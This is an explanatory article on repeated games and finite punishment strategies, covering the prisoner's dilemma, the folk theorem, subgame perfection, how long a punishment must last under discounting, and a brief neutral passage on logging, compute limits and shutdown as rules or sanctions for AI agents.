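# Finite punishment and cooperation in repeated interactions, from the folk theorem to AI agents

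## What is a repeated game, and what counts as punishment in it?

In game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, a repeated game is a mathematical model of players who face the same situation repeatedly and can base each choice on what happened before. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2005) gives as typical cases firms that set prices every month while watching their rivals, and farmers who share a pasture. In both, someone can profit today by letting the others down but will have to deal with them again tomorrow. The question here is how the others should respond, and in particular whether it is enough to retaliate for a fixed number of rounds and then stop.

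### One round of the prisoner's dilemma

In a repeated game, the players play the same single-round game, called the stage game, over and over. Most of what follows uses the prisoner's dilemma as the stage game. Two players, A and B, choose at the same moment whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D), and no outside authority enforces their promises. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
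|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting either way, so A doesn't need to guess what B will do. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had cooperated.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which each player's choice is the best reply to the others'. Mutual defection is the only one in this table. The numbers have to stand for everything a player cares about. The Academy points out that if they were only sums of money, a perfectly rational player might cooperate out of concern for the other's income.

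### Histories, strategies and punishment

Now suppose the same two players play the game every day. The history at any point is the list of what each player has done in every round so far. A strategy is a complete rule that gives an action for every possible history, including those that would never arise if the player followed it. With two actions per player, there is one (empty) history before the first round, four after it and sixteen after the second, so a strategy for three rounds specifies 21 actions. Threats depend on this completeness, because "If you defect, I will defect" is an instruction for a history that both players hope to avoid.

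In game theory, monitoring is how players learn about each other's past actions, and they can respond only to what they learn. Monitoring is perfect if everyone sees every past action, as in the examples below. It is imperfect if players get only a noisy signal of those actions, as when a firm sees its sales fall but can't tell whether a rival secretly cut prices or overall demand dropped.

In this theory, players punish each other only by changing how they play. When one player deviates from what the strategies prescribe, the others switch to actions that leave the deviator worse off than before. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only way to do that is to defect, but other stage games offer more options. For example, firms that have quietly agreed to hold back output can flood the market for a while and push a cheat's profit down to zero. The Academy gives this as a case of punishment harsher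 than any equilibrium of the single round.

Most of the theory assumes that the rounds never end, although no real interaction lasts forever. Osborne and Rubinstein (1994), in the chapter *Repeated Games*, argue that a model should reflect how the players see their situation. They favor an endless game when players believe after each round that another will come, and a finite one when players clearly see a last round ahead.

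### What an endless stream of payoffs is worth

A player who weighs a gain today against retaliation later needs some way to compare endless streams of payoffs. There are three in common use, and they can disagree. Take a stream that starts with a loss of 1, then a gain of 2, then nothing: −1, 2, 0, 0, 0, … Compare it with getting nothing at all: 0, 0, 0, 0, …

By the limit of means, a stream is worth its long-run average. The running average of the stream with the early loss goes −1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on down to 0, so the two streams are exactly equal. No finite stretch of rounds counts. (Some streams have averages that swing about forever without settling. The formal definition therefore compares two streams directly: one is better if its average lead per round stays above some fixed positive number from some round onwards.)

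The overtaking criterion uses the running total of the difference instead of the average. That total goes −1, 1, 1, 1, … and stays at 1, so the stream with the early loss is strictly better. As with the average, a round in the far future counts as much as a round today, but under overtaking a finite gain or loss matters.

Discounting gives later payoffs less weight. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of a payoff one round later relative to the same payoff now. A payoff two rounds later has weight δ², and so on. The stream with the early loss is then worth −1 + 2δ. At δ = 0.4 this is −0.2, so a player would prefer a payoff of zero. When δ is above 1/2, the player would prefer the stream. Game theorists usually multiply the discounted sum by (1 − δ), which puts repeated-game payoffs on the same scale as the table above, so getting 3 in every round forever is worth 3.

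δ can also stand for the probability that another round takes place. A player who thinks the game has a 0.9 probability of continuing after each round weighs future payoffs the same way as one who is certain it will continue but values a payoff 10 percent less for each round it is delayed.

The limit of means is the unusual criterion, and the theorem at the centre of this subject relies on it. Suppose one stream gives 1 immediately and nothing afterwards, while another gives nothing for a million rounds and then 1 per round forever. The second stream is better by the limit of means, and would be even if the wait were a billion rounds. With discounting at δ = 0.9, 22 empty rounds are enough to make the first stream better. Osborne and Rubinstein concede that the limit of means may look strange at first in this respect, and offer nationalist struggles as an example of people putting overwhelming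 weight on the long run.

### Three rules a player can follow by hand

Grim trigger is the harshest of the common rules. A player following it cooperates until either player defects, then defects forever.

To play tit-for-tat, cooperate in the first round and from then on copy whatever the other player did in the round before.

In a finite punishment strategy, a player cooperates until someone defects, then defects for k rounds whatever the other player does, and then cooperates again until the next defection. The number k is fixed in advance. Osborne and Rubinstein draw such strategies as machines that move between states. Grim trigger needs two states, while punishing for three rounds needs four, one for cooperating and one for each round of punishment.

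Suppose both players follow the same rule, except that B defects once, in round 3. Each cell shows A's action, then B's.

| Rule | Rounds 1–2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defection | CC | CC | CC | CC | CC | CC | CC | 24 | 24 |
| Grim trigger | CC | CD | DD | DD | DD | DD | DD | 11 | 16 |
| Tit-for-tat | CC | CD | DC | CD | DC | CD | DC | 21 | 21 |
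| Finite punishment, k = 3 | CC | CD | DD | DD | DD | CC | CC | 15 | 20 |

B loses points overall under every rule, at least when all eight rounds count equally. Under grim trigger, B's loss grows by 2 with every further round, whereas under finite punishment it stops at 4. Under tit-for-tat, a single defection leads the two players to take turns defecting without end. A also loses points, despite having done nothing wrong. Under finite punishment, A loses 9 points, 3 from B's defection and 6 from the punishment itself.

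### Threats that nobody would carry out

In a repeated game, a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player gains by switching to another strategy while the others keep theirs. This is a weak test for threats. A threat that works never has to be carried out, so strategies can pass the test even if the player making the threat would be better off not carrying it out.

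Suppose a parent driving the family to the seaside tells the quarrelling children that one more shout means turning round and going home. If the children believe it, they keep quiet and the parent never has to carry out the threat. But the threat is not credible, because the parent would lose the holiday too and so drives on if one of them shouts anyway.

*Notes for Repeated Games* (Modica, 2025) gives a numerical example of this. Two players each get 6 per round while both keep to an agreement. One of them can get 7 for one round by cheating. The other can respond with an action that holds the cheater to 0 from then on, but the punisher then gets −1 per round, when carrying on as before would have given at least 1. If the potential cheater is patient and believes the threat, nobody cheats, and the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. But once cheating has happened, the punisher would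 do better not to carry out the threat.

Reinhard Selten's 1965 concept of subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats. It requires that no player can gain by deviating alone from their strategy after any history, including histories that the strategies would never produce. It must therefore be worthwhile to punish a deviator when the time comes, to punish a player who fails to do so, and so on.

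The punishments in grim trigger pass this test in the prisoner's dilemma, because the best reply to someone who will defect forever is to defect. Finite punishment is credible for nearly the same reason. The other player will defect for k rounds whatever the punished player does, so cooperating during those rounds gains nothing. Whether k rounds are enough to deter defection is a separate question, and depends on how much the players value future payoffs.

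With the payoffs in his own example, Modica finds that tit-for-tat is subgame-perfect only if δ is exactly 1/2. With the payoffs used here, it isn't subgame-perfect for any δ. After mutual cooperation, a player who defects once starts the alternation 5, 0, 5, 0, …, worth 5/(1 + δ). Continuing to cooperate gives a steady 3, which is at least as good only if δ is at least 2/3. After mutual defection, tit-for-tat gives both players 1 per round forever. A player who cooperates once instead starts the alternation 0, 5, 0, 5, …, worth 5δ/(1 + δ), which is more than 1 if δ exceeds 1/4. Tit-for-tat would therefore be subgame-perfect only if δ were both at least 2/3 and at most 1/4, which is impossible.

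### How low a player can be held

The harshest punishment available sets a floor, the minmax payoff: the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible. To find A's minmax payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, go through B's options. If B cooperates, A's best response brings 5. If B defects, A's best response brings 1. B, wanting to hurt A, picks the smaller:

minmax payoff of A = min(5, 1) = 1

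B can't push A's payoff below 1 by randomizing. If B cooperates with probability p, A gets 1 + 4p by defecting, which is smallest at p = 0. By symmetry, B's minmax payoff is also 1. This happens to equal the payoff from mutual defection, which is why punishment in this game looks so much like an ordinary breakdown of cooperation.

A payoff profile is a list of average payoffs, one for each player. It is feasible if some mixture of stage-game outcomes produces it. Alternating between mutual cooperation and rounds in which only A defects gives A an average of 4 and B an average of 1.5, so (4, 1.5) is feasible. No mixture gives both players an average of 4, so (4, 4) is not feasible.

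A payoff profile is individually rational if every player gets at least their minmax payoff, and strictly individually rational if every player gets more. The profile (4, 1.5) is strictly individually rational. If A alone defects in three rounds out of four, the average payoffs become (4.5, 0.75). This profile is feasible but not individually rational, and B would not accept it, because B can guarantee at least 1 by defecting in every round.

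### The folk theorem and its name

These two conditions are almost the only limits on what repetition can sustain. The classical folk theorem is that, when players care about their long-run average payoffs, the payoffs they can get in Nash equilibria of an endlessly repeated game are exactly the feasible and individually rational ones. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, state a version for players who discount the future only a little, and its proof takes a few lines. Everyone plays as agreed until some player deviates, and then the others hold that player to the minmax payoff forever. The brief gain from deviating can't make up for this punishment if players give the future enough weight.

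The folk theorem is named after folklore because, as Rosenmüller writes in *Folk Theorems*, no one explicitly claimed the result. In the 1950s several game theorists suspected that rational players could cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma that went on long enough, and R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa discussed the idea in their 1957 textbook. Robert Aumann stated the result precisely and generally and proved it in 1959, but the name stuck. It now covers a family of results, as MathWorld's entry *Folk Theorem* notes, which differ in how players value the future and which kind of equilibrium they reach.

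Fudenberg and Maskin note that with grim punishments, it may not be in the other players' interest to go on punishing forever after a deviation. The perfect folk theorem addresses this by replacing Nash equilibrium with subgame-perfect equilibrium, so that punishment has to be "credible" (Sorin 2023). Aumann and Lloyd Shapley and, independently, Ariel Rubinstein proved the theorem in the 1970s. For limit-of-means payoffs, the theorem needs only finite punishment.

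### Compute limits, logs and shutdown

When the players are AI agents, meaning software systems that choose and carry out actions on their own, logging, shutdown and limits on computing power can be either rules of the game or sanctions. They are rules when they apply however an agent behaves: computing power restricts which strategies an agent can run, logs determine what others learn about its past actions, and the risk of shutdown makes another round less likely. They are sanctions when they depend on the history of play, as when an operator responds to a violation by cutting an agent's computing budget, logging it more closely or switching it off for k rounds. Shutdown can therefore weaken cooperation by making future rounds less likely, or support it by giving an agent a reason to avoid violations.

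## What does the perfect folk theorem for limit-of-means payoffs establish?

When players care only about their long-run average payoffs, no punishment has to last forever. Osborne and Rubinstein (1994), in *A Course in Game Theory*, show that every feasible and strictly individually rational payoff profile of the stage game is the payoff profile of some subgame-perfect equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. They prove this by constructing an equilibrium with punishments of a fixed length.

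The theorem holds for any number of players and any finite table of payoffs in the stage game, but it assumes much more about the repetition. The game must never end, and players must compare streams of payoffs by the limit of means, without discounting. Everyone must see what everyone else did in every past round. The equilibrium only has to withstand deviations by one player at a time. In Osborne and Rubinstein's construction, if two players break the agreement in the same round, nobody punishes either of them. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a firm protection against two rivals who agree to cheat it together.

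Aumann and Shapley wrote up their proof in a 1976 manuscript, and Rubinstein's followed in a Hebrew University research memorandum in May 1977. Aumann and Shapley's manuscript came out as a book chapter in 1994. *Long-term competition* (Aumann and Shapley, 1994) introduces the subject as a way to model how nations behave during a continuing international rivalry. An overwhelming concern for the long run is less odd in that setting than it would be for two shops on the same street.

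The classical folk theorem had already shown that the same payoffs can be reached in equilibrium, but it relied on threats that the players might not want to carry out. Under the limit of means, all of those payoffs can still be reached when every threat has to be credible. Rubinstein (1979), in *Equilibrium in Supergames with the Overtaking Criterion*, had the impression that subgame perfection doesn't narrow the Nash equilibria down to a small set of solutions.

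### Why grim trigger fails when punishing is costly

The example from Modica's notes, in which one player can get 7 instead of 6 by cheating, illustrates the problem the theorem deals with. One player chooses a row and the other a column, and the row player's payoff is listed first.

| | Column plays L | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays U | 6, 6 | 0, −1 |
| Row plays D | 7, 1 | 0, −1 |

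Suppose the players agree on U and L. The column player has no reason to deviate, since R would bring −1 instead of 6. But the row player can get 7 by switching to D.

Letting cooperation break down punishes a player who deviates in the prisoner's dilemma, but not in this game. The column player does better with L whatever the row player does, and the row player's best reply to L is D. The only equilibrium of the single round is D and L, which is the outcome the row player wanted. To hurt the row player, the column player has to choose R, which holds the row player to 0 but also lowers the column player's own payoff.

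Under grim trigger, the column player answers a single D with R forever. This threat isn't credible, because going back to L would give the column player at least 1 per round instead of −1. That remains true under the limit of means, because the criterion ignores only losses that eventually end, and this loss is permanent.

### Punish for k rounds, then go back

The proof replaces the endless punishment with the following strategies.

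1. The players follow the agreed path as long as nobody deviates alone.
2. If one player does, the others hold that player to the minmax payoff for k rounds. The deviator plays the best reply in the meantime.
3. After k rounds, everyone returns to the start of the agreed path, whatever anyone did during the punishment.

Take an agreement that gives some player the same payoff w in every round. Let v be the player's minmax payoff, and M the most the player can get in any single round. A deviation and the punishment for it take up k + 1 rounds. The player gets at most M in the first of them and at most v in each of the others, whereas complying would have brought w every time. The deviation brings no gain over these rounds if

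M + kv ≤ (k + 1)w, which is the same as k ≥ (M − w)/(w − v).

Because w is greater than v, some finite k is always large enough. If the players' payoffs differ, the group can use the largest k that any of them requires.

A player can't raise their long-run average above w even by deviating repeatedly. Each completed cycle of cheating and punishment leaves the player with no more than complying would have, so their running total is never more than M − w ahead of the total from complying. That lead shrinks to zero when divided by an ever larger number of rounds.

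The punishers could also deviate by refusing to punish. Suppose the column player in the example is supposed to play R for k rounds but plays L instead. Play still returns to the agreed path on schedule, so the refusal changes the column player's payoff in at most k rounds and leaves the average at 6. The column player cannot repeatedly profit from such refusals, because a Nash equilibrium holds the other players' strategies fixed, and the row player's strategy is to comply from now on.

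After any history, play returns to the agreed path within a finite number of rounds and stays there. Every player's average payoff from that point on is therefore w. No player can gain by deviating alone, so the strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

Osborne and Rubinstein note that with discounting, it's enough to check deviations that last a single round. This isn't enough under the limit of means. Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma always cooperate, even after the other defects. Neither can raise their average by defecting once or even a thousand times, but a player who defects in every round gets an average of 5 instead of 3, so the proof also has to cover deviations that last forever.

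### How many rounds are enough

In the costly-punishment game, the row player has M = 7, w = 6 and v = 0. The formula gives k ≥ 1/6, so one round of punishment is enough. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, M = 5, w = 3 and v = 1, which gives k ≥ 1. One round is again enough, which meets the bound exactly. The table shows the long-run average payoff of a player who cheats whenever the other player is back on the agreed path.

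| Rounds of punishment (k) | Prisoner's dilemma | Costly-punishment game, row player |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 7 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.75 |
| *Complying throughout* | *3* | *6* |

With k = 1, the habitual defector in the prisoner's dilemma gets 5, 1, 5, 1, …, which averages 3, the same as cooperating. The row player in the other game gets 7, 0, 7, 0, … and loses heavily.

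Osborne and Rubinstein use a more cautious rule. They find the largest gain any player could get by deviating from any outcome in the table, including outcomes nobody agreed on, and make the punishment long enough to cancel that gain for every player. In the costly-punishment game, the largest gain is 7, which the column player would get by moving from R to L while the row player plays U. Their rule therefore gives two rounds of punishment, though one would be enough. They had no need to keep the punishment short, because a few extra rounds don't change a player's payoff under the limit of means.

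### Agreements that favor one player

Many of the payoff profiles that the theorem covers require the players to rotate between outcomes. To reach (4, 1.5) in the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the players alternate between mutual cooperation and rounds in which only A defects. (Osborne and Rubinstein allow only mixtures whose weights are fractions of whole numbers, so that a finite cycle reaches the average exactly.)

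The number of punishment rounds needed then depends on when the punishment begins. B gets 3 in the first round of each cycle and 0 in the second. If A punishes immediately, B can defect in the first round, collect 5, and skip the second, so A needs seven rounds of punishment to cancel the advantage. Osborne and Rubinstein avoid this complication by having the players finish the cycle before the punishment starts. B can still defect in both rounds, gaining 2 in the first and 1 in the second, but then loses 0.5 in each round of punishment compared with the agreed average of 1.5, so six rounds cancel the total gain of 3.

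As the agreement gets worse for B, the punishment has to get longer. In the table, A defects alone in every round without mutual cooperation, and punishment doesn't start until the cycle ends.

| Mutual cooperation | A's average | B's average | B's gain from cheating for one cycle | B's loss per round of punishment | Rounds of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
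| 1 round in 2 | 4 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 2 rounds in 5 | 4.2 | 1.2 | 7 | 0.2 | 35 |
| 1 round in 3 | 4.33 | 1 | 4 | 0 | No fixed number is enough |

In the last row, the agreement gives B exactly the minmax payoff, so w = v and the formula would divide by zero. Punishment can't make B worse off than the agreement does. For any k, B can cheat, receive the usual average during the k rounds of punishment, and cheat again. B's gain per round shrinks as k grows but never reaches zero.

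Osborne and Rubinstein exclude this case by requiring strict individual rationality. Fudenberg and Maskin note in a footnote that the theorem also holds here under the limit of means, and Rubinstein's statement of the 1970s result includes this case too. One way to support it is to make each punishment longer than the last. Suppose A punishes B's first offense for one round, the second for two, and so on, where an offense means cheating for a whole cycle. After 100 offenses, B has gained 400 points over 5,350 rounds, or about 0.075 per round. After 10,000 offenses, the gain is about 0.0008 per round, and it keeps falling toward zero. Each punishment is finite, but there is no limit on how long later ones can be. Punishments of a fixed length k support every strictly individually rational profile, but can fail at the boundary.

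### Punishing at random

So far, the punishers have used fixed actions, but a player can sometimes punish more severely by being unpredictable. Suppose A and B each choose heads or tails, and A gets 1 if the choices match and 0 if they don't. A can match any fixed choice by B and get 1, but if B tosses a coin, A can't expect more than 1/2. Allowing random punishments therefore lowers A's minmax payoff from 1 to 1/2, so the theorem covers more payoff profiles.

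The other players see only heads or tails, so they can't tell whether B really tossed the coin. According to Fudenberg and Maskin, the original proofs assumed either that players could observe the randomization itself or that nobody randomized. They add that their own methods extend the theorem to players who observe only each other's actions.

### Why a finite punishment works when only averages count

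Payoffs in any finite stretch of rounds don't affect the limit of means, so it may seem strange that a finite punishment of k rounds deters anything. Suppose k = 1 and the row player in the costly-punishment game cheats in round 3. The table compares what happens if the column player punishes in round 4 with what happens if the column player stays with L.

| | Rounds 1–2 | 3 | 4 | 5 onwards | Long-run average |
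|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row, if column punishes | 6 | 7 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Row, if column doesn't punish | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Column, if column punishes | 6 | 1 | −1 | 6 | 6 |
| Column, if column doesn't punish | 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

All four averages are 6. The punishment takes 7 points from the row player, who is indifferent to the loss under the limit of means. The theorem therefore doesn't show that players are deterred from a single deviation. A player who cheats once and then complies is exactly as well off under this criterion as one who never cheated, whether or not they are punished.

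The punishment prevents players from profiting by cheating in a lasting share of the rounds. A player who cheats at every opportunity is punished for k rounds each time, and these rounds lower the player's average payoff because they recur as often as the cheating. Cheating that continues forever but becomes ever rarer doesn't change the average. If a player in the prisoner's dilemma defects in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and is never punished, the first million rounds contain 19 defections. These bring 38 extra points, or 0.000038 per round, and the gain per round goes to zero as the game continues.

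The same arithmetic explains why players are willing to punish. The column player gives up 2 points by choosing R instead of L in round 4, but, as Modica explains, no finite sequence of payoffs, however low, affects the overall average. The column player is therefore indifferent between punishing and not punishing. Indifference is enough for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires only that nobody gains by departing from their strategy.

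The proof depends on this tie. If the 2 points mattered to the column player, that player would skip the punishment. They do matter under the overtaking criterion and under discounting, so the versions of the theorem for those criteria need additional threats against players who fail to punish, or rewards for those who do.

### Computable strategies are enough

A strategy must cover infinitely many possible histories, so it could be a rule that no computer program can follow. Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, restate the theorem in a form that rules this out. They call a strategy computable if a Turing machine, an idealized computer with unlimited memory, can work out the next action from any finite history. If the stage game's payoffs are rational numbers, then for every individually rational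 payoff profile that a finite cycle can produce, there is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which all strategies are computable. They include the boundary case and credit the proof to earlier literature.

For strictly individually rational profiles, the strategies need only a small, fixed memory. A player has to know the current position in the cycle, whether anyone has deviated and who it was, and how many rounds of punishment remain. Osborne and Rubinstein's machines, which move between a limited number of states, can store all of this. With one-round punishments, the costly-punishment game takes three states, one for the agreed path and one for punishing each player. The alternating agreement worth (4, 1.5), with its six-round punishments, takes 16. The growing punishments at the boundary require a player to count offenses without any upper limit, so a machine with a fixed number of states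 can't carry them out, though a program with unlimited memory can.

A player who can run an equilibrium strategy may still be unable to compute a best reply to another player's program. Dargaj and Simonsen's main result is that in every two-player game where a player can get more than the minmax payoff, the opponent has a computable strategy to which best replies exist, but none of them is computable.

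They build such strategies by having one player test the other. Every computer program is given a number, and B checks what A does in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, with one round for each program. In the test round for program t, A should choose one action if the program, run on its own number, stops with the output 0, and a different action if it stops with any other output. If it never stops, either action will do. B runs the programs for more and more steps, and if B finds a wrong answer, B holds A to the minmax payoff forever. A player who always answered correctly would get the full agreed average, so a best reply exists. But a classical result in the theory of computation implies that no program can answer every question correctly. The tests become so rare that they don't affect anyone's average.

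When computable strategies form an equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching to any other strategy, computable or not. The result matters for a program designed to identify the strategy it faces and then calculate the best reply.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that players could sustain a given payoff profile, not that they will. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium for both players to defect in every round, whatever has happened before, because neither can gain by cooperating with someone who always defects. The set of equilibrium outcomes is so large that Osborne and Rubinstein say the notion of equilibrium "lacks predictive power." They consider the stable social norms uncovered by the proofs more interesting than the payoffs the folk theorems permit. One such norm is to punish for a while and then return to normal.

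The theorem also does not explain how the players come to follow the same norm. Each strategy in the proof is a best reply to the others, so the players must share an understanding of the agreement, what counts as breaking it and how long the punishment lasts. Suppose A in the prisoner's dilemma believes that punishments last one round, while B believes they last three. If A defects, A returns to cooperating two rounds before B does, and A sees B's continued defection as a new offense.

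The theorem also doesn't determine how soon cooperation begins. Two players could defect for the first million rounds and then cooperate, punishing each later defection for one round. Their long-run average payoff would still be 3, the same as if they had cooperated from the start, and this too is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Someone who observed the pair for any finite time might see only defection.

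### Is it reasonable to ignore every finite stretch?

Rubinstein's 1979 paper noted the drawback that the limit of means ignores any finite interval of time. Everything a person, firm or government experiences happens within a finite interval, so the criterion, taken literally, describes players who don't care about anything that will ever happen to them.

The usual defense of the criterion is that it approximates great patience. Fudenberg and Maskin note that players in most games of economic interest are not completely patient, but they find the case without discounting interesting as an approximation. Osborne and Rubinstein make the approximation precise. If a player prefers one stream to another by the limit of means, the player also prefers it under discounting when δ is close enough to 1. In the earlier choice between 1 now and 1 per round forever after a million empty rounds, the distant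 payments are worth about 4.5 at δ = 0.99999, so the discounting player also chooses the distant payments.

This defense works for the half of the proof that concerns the deviator, but not for the half that concerns the punishers. A player who prefers complying to cheating forever under the limit of means will also prefer it when δ is close enough to 1. But the punishers are indifferent between punishing and not punishing under the limit of means, and Osborne and Rubinstein's result applies only when one payoff stream is better than the other. In the costly-punishment game, the column player gets −1 by punishing in round 4 and 1 by not punishing, with the same payoffs afterwards. Not punishing is therefore better at any δ below 1, even 0.99999, so the strategies in the proof fail at every such δ.

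Fudenberg and Maskin show that two sufficiently patient players can still reach any strictly individually rational payoff profile in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and that with more players, exceptions arise only in quite degenerate games. But the players need a different punishment, one that the punisher has a reason to carry out.

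## How long must a punishment last when the future is discounted?

When players discount the future, a player who defects gains now and is punished later, when points count for less. To deter defection, the punishment must be long enough or harsh enough to outweigh the gain after discounting. This assumes for now that the other player will carry out the punishment. Whether they will is a separate problem when punishing also loses them points.

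### What k rounds cost a defector

Call T the payoff of a lone defector, R the payoff from mutual cooperation and P the payoff from mutual defection. In the standard prisoner's dilemma these are 5, 3 and 1. Suppose A answers a defection by defecting for k rounds and then cooperates again. If B defects once, B gains T − R in that round. In each of the next k rounds B gets P at best, where cooperation would have brought R, and so loses R − P. With these later losses discounted, defecting doesn't pay if

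T − R ≤ (R − P)(δ + δ² + … + δᵏ).

With the standard payoffs, T − R and R − P are both 2, so δ + δ² + … + δᵏ has to be at least 1. One round of punishment fails at every δ below 1, because B gains 2 now and the 2 it loses later is discounted. Under the limit of means, one round was just enough. Two rounds work if δ is at least about 0.618.

If defecting once leaves B worse off, so does defecting again each time A returns to cooperation, because each repetition is the same trade at a later date.

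Osborne (2017) derives the same thresholds in *ECO316*, a set of lecture slides, for a game in which T, R and P are 3, 2 and 1. They are the same because only the ratio of T − R to R − P matters, and it is 1 in both games. The ratio is also 1 for two firms with equal costs that compete on price. Each firm gets half the monopoly profit while they cooperate. A firm that undercuts slightly takes nearly all of it for one round, and a price war then leaves both with nothing, so the gain and the loss per round are each half the monopoly profit. With three firms, the gain is two thirds and the loss per round is one third, so the ratio is 2.

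| Rounds of punishment (k) | Smallest δ, standard prisoner's dilemma or two price-setting firms | Smallest δ, three price-setting firms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None below 1 | None below 1 |
| 2 | 0.618 | None below 1 |
| 3 | 0.544 | 0.811 |
| 4 | 0.519 | 0.741 |
| 5 | 0.509 | 0.709 |
| 10 | 0.5002 | 0.671 |
| Endless | 0.5 | 0.667 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a five-round punishment deters nearly every player that endless punishment would. Only players with δ between 0.5 and 0.509 would cooperate under grim trigger but not under a five-round punishment. Players this impatient give little weight to later rounds. At δ = 0.5, the first three rounds carry seven eighths of the weight of the whole future. Patient players do care about distant rounds, but a short punishment is enough to deter them. At δ = 0.9, B gains 2 points by defecting but loses 3.42 over two rounds of punishment, or 18 if the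 punishment is endless.

The number of punishment rounds needed depends on the temptation to defect. That number, k, must be greater than (T − R)/(R − P), the gain from defecting divided by the loss from one round of punishment, because k discounted losses add up to less than k full ones. If the gain is ten times the loss, ten rounds can't deter defection. Eleven rounds deter it only if δ is at least 0.984, twenty only if it is at least 0.928, and endless punishment only if it is at least 0.909.

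In the standard game, no threat supports cooperation in every round when δ is below 0.5, because the worst that A can impose is 1 per round forever. The same limit applies if δ is the chance that the game continues. Less patient players could still take turns. Suppose each defects alone in alternate rounds, and both defect forever if either breaks the pattern. The player whose turn it is to cooperate then gets 0, 5, 0, 5, … by doing so, which is at least as good as the 1 per round from defecting when δ is 0.25 or higher.

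### Both players have to enter the punishment

These thresholds show when a player gains nothing by defecting first. Subgame perfection also requires that neither player can gain by departing from the strategy after a defection. *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a set of course notes, shows that grim trigger fails this test if each player reacts only to the other's defections. The defector would then cooperate for one more round against someone who is certain to defect, and get 0 instead of 1.

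With finite punishment, a mistake can also set off punishments that never end. Let k = 2 and let B defect by mistake in round 3. A punishes B by defecting in rounds 4 and 5. B cooperates in round 4 because A has cooperated through round 3, but then treats A's defection as an offense and defects in rounds 5 and 6. A returns to cooperation in round 6, sees B defect, and starts a new punishment, so the cycle repeats.

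In the course notes, the remedy is for both players to enter the punishment phase when either one defects. They both defect for k rounds and then return to cooperation together.

### Friedman's theorem

Endless punishment works in many games besides the prisoner's dilemma. By a theorem that Friedman published in 1971, if an outcome gives every player more than a Nash equilibrium of the stage game does, sufficiently patient players can sustain it in every round of a subgame-perfect equilibrium. They keep to the outcome until someone deviates, then play the stage-game equilibrium forever, which economists call Nash reversion. The threat is credible because each player's action in every punishment round is a best reply to the others' actions. According to Fudenberg and Maskin, Friedman was explicitly concerned only with Nash equilibria of the repeated game, but his strategies are also subgame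 perfect.

If a player gets w under the agreement, d from the best deviation and e in the stage-game equilibrium, the player's patience δ must be at least (d − w)/(d − e). For the standard prisoner's dilemma this is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Modica applies the theorem to a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and total output determines the price. He assumes that n identical firms face a linear demand curve and agree to split the monopoly output equally. The formula gives a smallest δ of (n + 1)²/(n² + 6n + 1), which is 0.53 for two firms, 0.75 for ten and 0.96 for a hundred. Members of a larger cartel must be more patient because each has a smaller share to lose and more to gain by producing more. Modica adds that a firm that badly needs cash may become less patient, and that collusion can then collapse even though nothing else in the market has changed.

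Friedman's theorem covers fewer agreements than the folk theorem. In the costly-punishment game, for example, reverting to the stage-game equilibrium would reward a player who cheats. Players need a harsher punishment to sustain such agreements.

### One harsh round instead of many mild ones

A harsher punishment can also replace a longer one. Modica's notes contain a small version of a Cournot market that Debraj Ray's lecture notes, *Repeated Games*, credit to the economist Dilip Abreu. Each of two firms chooses a low (L), medium (M) or high (H) output. The game is the same for both firms, so the table gives only one firm's payoff.

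| Firm's own output | Other firm chooses L | Other firm chooses M | Other firm chooses H |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| M | 15 | 7 | −4 |
| H | 7 | 5 | −15 |

The firms would like to stay at L and get 10 each, but either can get 15 for one round by switching to M. In a single round, the only equilibrium is for both to choose M. If both choose M forever after a deviation, the deviator loses 3 in each later round, which offsets the gain of 5 if δ is at least 0.625.

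Now suppose that after any deviation both firms choose H once and then go back to L. A deviator gains 5, then loses 25 in the next round by getting −15 instead of 10. That would deter cheating when δ is at least 0.2, if the deviator also chose H in the punishment round.

But a firm can escape the −15 by choosing L, which earns 0 against H. The strategies therefore restart the punishment whenever a firm fails to choose H during it. A firm that refuses gains 15 points now, but gets −15 instead of 10 in the following round. It does at least as well by accepting the punishment if 15 ≤ 25δ, so δ has to be at least 0.6. The same condition applies to the firm that did nothing wrong, since it also has to choose H and gets −15.

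When δ is between 0.6 and 0.625, one bad round followed by a return to full cooperation can therefore sustain cooperation even though permanent reversion cannot. The contrast is sharper with mild punishments that end.

| Response to a deviation | Deviator's payoffs after deviating | Smallest δ |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose M for two rounds | 7, 7, then 10 | 0.884 |
| Both choose M for three rounds | 7, 7, 7, then 10 | 0.734 |
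| Both choose M forever | 7 in every round | 0.625 |
| Both choose H for one round | −15, then 10 | 0.6 |
| Deviator chooses M against H once, then L against M forever | −4, then 3 | 0.571 |
| Deviator chooses L against H forever | 0 in every round | 0.533 |

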